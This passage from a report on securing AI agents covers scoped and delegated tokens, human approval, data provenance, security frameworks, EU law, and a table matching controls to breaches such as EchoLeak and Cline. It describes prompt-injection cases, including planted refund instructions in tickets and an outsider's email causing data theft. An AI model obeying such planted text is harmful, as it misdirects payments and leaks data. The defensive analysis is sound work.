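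A short token lifetime is not enough if the attacker also steals refresh tokens, which are used to get new tokens. Drift held refresh tokens. Fisher and Galluzzo also recommend Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the program proves with each request that it holds a private key. This prevents someone who copies only the token from using it, but it doesn't stop an intruder who controls the machine where the key is stored.

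On 15 September, NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines' recommendations to federal agencies and cloud providers cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

A narrow token limits prompt injection without preventing it. If a ticket contains an instruction to pay a refund but the assistant holds only a token for reading order 1234, the payment service will reject the request. If the task is a refund, the assistant needs a token that allows one, and planted text could still change the amount or the recipient. The company can prevent this by writing both into the token, for example £18 to the card that paid for order 1234. Like Hardy's capability, such a token combines the right to act with the specific thing acted on. But an employee or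 ordinary software has to determine the amount, because the ticket may already have misled the model.

Booth and colleagues leave open how to apply least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines from several sources. A user might be allowed to see each source but not the combined answer. For example, two tax totals that the user is allowed to see could together reveal one person's tax.

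### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the employee asks a support agent to settle a complaint, the support agent passes the payment to a refund agent, and the refund agent calls the payment service. The simplest design hands the employee's token down the line, which gives every agent all her rights. A safer design exchanges the token at each step for a narrower one, so that

rights(refund agent) ⊆ rights(support agent) ⊆ rights(employee)

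where ⊆ means that the first set of rights lies within the second. An employee who can refund up to £100 could give the support agent a limit of £50 for one order, and the support agent could pass on a limit of £18. No agent could give away a right it didn't have.

The two-name token handles a single step of delegation well. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that over several steps, the record of who is acting, who is accountable and what they may do can fragment. RFC 8693 allows a token to list earlier agents in the chain, but only as information. The receiving service is supposed to base its decision on the original person and the current agent. A payment service would therefore need its own rule to refuse any request that had passed through an agent exposed to strangers' text.

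Standards bodies are still working on this. Fisher and Galluzzo describe Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry the original authorisation along a chain and narrow it at each step. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that three groups discussed agent identity at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan, an identity specialist, found much of the discussion familiar because the participants' community had worked on delegation and accountability for decades.

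In the hypothetical revenue department, an instruction hidden in an attachment passed through three agents and triggered a refund. Narrowing would have helped if the paying agent had needed a token derived from an official's approval of that refund, because the hidden text couldn't have supplied one. But if officials had given the agents standing authority to pay up to 5,000 rupees, every token in the chain would have been valid and the refund would have gone through.

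An agent may also serve several people at once, which South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats as a separate case. If an agent answers questions in a chat that includes a manager and a trainee, the cautious rule is to use only information that both may read. The agent will then sometimes refuse to give the manager information she could open herself.

Booth and colleagues exclude retrieval from NIST's project and postpone the question of outside agents from untrusted sources, both of which affect the retailer. A customer's AI agent might submit a complaint using the customer's password, and the retailer would have trouble telling the agent from the customer. According to Fisher and Galluzzo, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, has only begun to work on credentials for such agents.

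### Asking a person to approve

Human approval is an old control that weakens as the number of requests grows. Fisher and Galluzzo compare it to login prompts on a phone. Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes send prompt after prompt until the tired owner accepts one, and an agent that keeps asking for permission can train its user to click "allow" in the same way. If the retailer's staff spent 30 seconds on each of 10,000 refunds, approvals would take about 83 hours a month. Reviewing only refunds above £20 would take less time and let staff give each one more attention.

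The Model Context Protocol also has a feature for requesting extra information from the user during a task, which someone could misuse to ask for a password. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way. Another way to reduce prompts, suggested by Fisher and Galluzzo, is to have a person approve a "flight plan" of actions in advance. This resembles CaMeL's method of planning before reading.

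### Provenance, integrity and access to data

The main official guidance on data is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. This voluntary guidance covers untrustworthy data suppliers, deliberate poisoning and data drift (gradual change in the data a system receives). Its recommendations include tracking where data came from, checking that nobody has altered it, encrypting it and controlling who can read it.

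Integrity checks carry over unchanged. Large training sets often consist of lists of web addresses, and the pages can change after someone compiles the list. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content there. If the list includes a hash of each page's original content, a developer who downloads the set later can discard pages that no longer match. But this check can't detect false or malicious content that was already on a page when the hash was recorded, so it would miss Graf and colleagues' planted comments if they were there by then.

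Provenance tracking needs adapting for retrieval and memory. A conventional database may record who last edited an entry. The retailer also needs to record the source of each passage in the retrieval store and each note in the assistant's memory, and to keep that record attached when the software splits, copies or summarises the text. The software can then apply rules, such as never using text from a customer's ticket to answer a question about refund policy.

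Access-aware retrieval applies conventional access control to this store. The software copies each document's permissions into the index and searches only the passages that the current user may read. Filtering before the search works better than filtering after it. If the software fetches the ten closest passages and then removes nine that the user can't see, the model receives only one, even if the eleventh and twelfth were permitted and relevant. The copied permissions can also go out of date. If the index updates nightly, an employee who leaves the payroll team at noon can still retrieve salary records that afternoon.

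Ordinary file permissions would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read the internal files that Copilot retrieved. The attack depended on an outsider's email entering the same session. Preventing that requires a separate rule about which sources may be combined.

The controls with no conventional equivalent are those that would stop a model from following instructions in text it should treat only as data. Official work increasingly assumes that some attacks will succeed. Booth and colleagues ask both what prevents an injection and what limits the damage after one. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Conventional software also needs monitoring and patching, but there a patch can completely fix a particular flaw.

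### How the frameworks divide the problem

The 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's NCSC wrote with CISA, follow four phases: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, grew out of a voluntary UK code of practice. It sets out 13 principles over five phases, the last of which covers disposing of models and data at the end of a system's life.

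In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit community known for its list of common web flaws, published a list of ten kinds of failure in AI agents. These include goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege.

NIST's draft taxonomy, released on 9 November 2026, classifies attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It includes a new index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST (2026)). NIST also proposed control overlays in August 2025, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to five kinds of AI use, including single agents and groups of agents. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, but it is optional for private companies.

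A ticket with a planted refund instruction would probably fall under these headings:

| Framework | Divides by | Where the planted instruction falls |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC guidelines | Phase of the system's life | Design, then monitoring during operation |
| ETSI standard | Principles within each phase | Secure design, testing and monitoring |
| OWASP agent list | Kind of failure | Goal hijacking, then tool misuse |
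| NIST taxonomy | Kind of attack and attacker | Indirect prompt injection |
| NIST overlays | Kind of deployment | Controls for a single agent |

These differences are mostly practical. A manager planning a project can follow the phases, while a tester may find a list of attacks or failures more useful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead organizes controls for developers by stage of an agent's work, with input checks where the agent perceives, plan checks where it plans, and permission limits where it acts.

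The two also differ in scope. OWASP includes cascading failures and rogue agents, which need no attacker, whereas NIST's taxonomy covers attacks. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake may therefore belong on OWASP's list but not in NIST's taxonomy. The same ambiguity inflated the counts in the incident surveys.

Booth and colleagues differ more sharply from the Five Eyes guidance on what agents should do. The guidance restricts agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but Booth and colleagues propose demonstrations in which agents take security actions and deploy software. They acknowledge that the security work is riskier because the data are sensitive. The positions are compatible if the guidance describes what is safe now and the demonstrations are preparation for later use, but a company reading both today would get different answers about whether to let an agent deploy code.

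### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a planted instruction that changes a system's output fits its general wording.

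The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. EU legislators postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The retailer's support assistant would probably fall into neither group. Its model provider may already have obligations, because since August 2025 the Act has required adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

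The ETSI standard is voluntary, and following it does not by itself prove compliance with the Act. Other laws apply whether or not a system uses AI. For example, if the assistant reveals a European customer's address to a stranger, the retailer has the same data protection duties as after an ordinary leak.

### Controls set against the breaches

The table matches controls to the breaches in the case reports in hindsight, with each attacker's route already known. An attacker blocked on that route might have found another.

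| Breach | Control | Link it could have broken |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Tokens tied to a private key, with limits on bulk exports | Using copied tokens to export customer records |
| LiteLLM, the developer | A pinned scanner, and publishing credentials available only to the publishing step | From the compromised scanner to the publishing credentials |
| LiteLLM, its users | Pinned versions with hashes | Downloading the malicious release |
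| Hugging Face | Isolated workers that hold no reusable secrets | From the dataset to internal clusters |
| Anthropic | Limits on what outside business software can reach | From the suppliers' software to internal messages and records |
| EchoLeak | Keeping unknown senders' email out of sessions with internal files | From the planted email to the stolen data |
| Cline | No command access for the issue agent, and a separate cache for releases | From the issue title to the publishing credentials |
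| Nx | Temporary publishing credentials | Reusing a stolen token to publish malicious versions |
| Meta | An ownership check outside the model | From the stranger's request to the changed email address |

Most of these controls are conventional. The main exception is the rule for EchoLeak, which restricts what a model may read together. The Anthropic row is the least certain because nobody has published the flaws or the exact route. For Cline, the table follows the route Khan demonstrated, which may not be the one the attacker used.

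Evidence that the controls work is mixed. Two of the breaches provide a small natural test. Pinning did protect users of LiteLLM's gateway image. At Hugging Face, the list of approved addresses worked as designed, but the intruder found another way in.

Laboratory evidence is stronger for limits on what an agent can do. A container kept attackers who had hijacked DB-GPT off the host computer, and CaMeL's strict mode reduced successful data injection to zero. In Iyer and Babu's tests, hiding unauthorised tools reduced successful attacks through planted instructions to zero. IBM's interviews suggest that companies with access controls had far fewer AI-related breaches than those without, though the two groups probably differed in other ways. The case for inventories, supplier contracts and chains of delegated tokens rests mainly on reasoning like that in the table. A fair test of inventories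 would compare how quickly companies with and without them found LiteLLM on their machines in March 2026.
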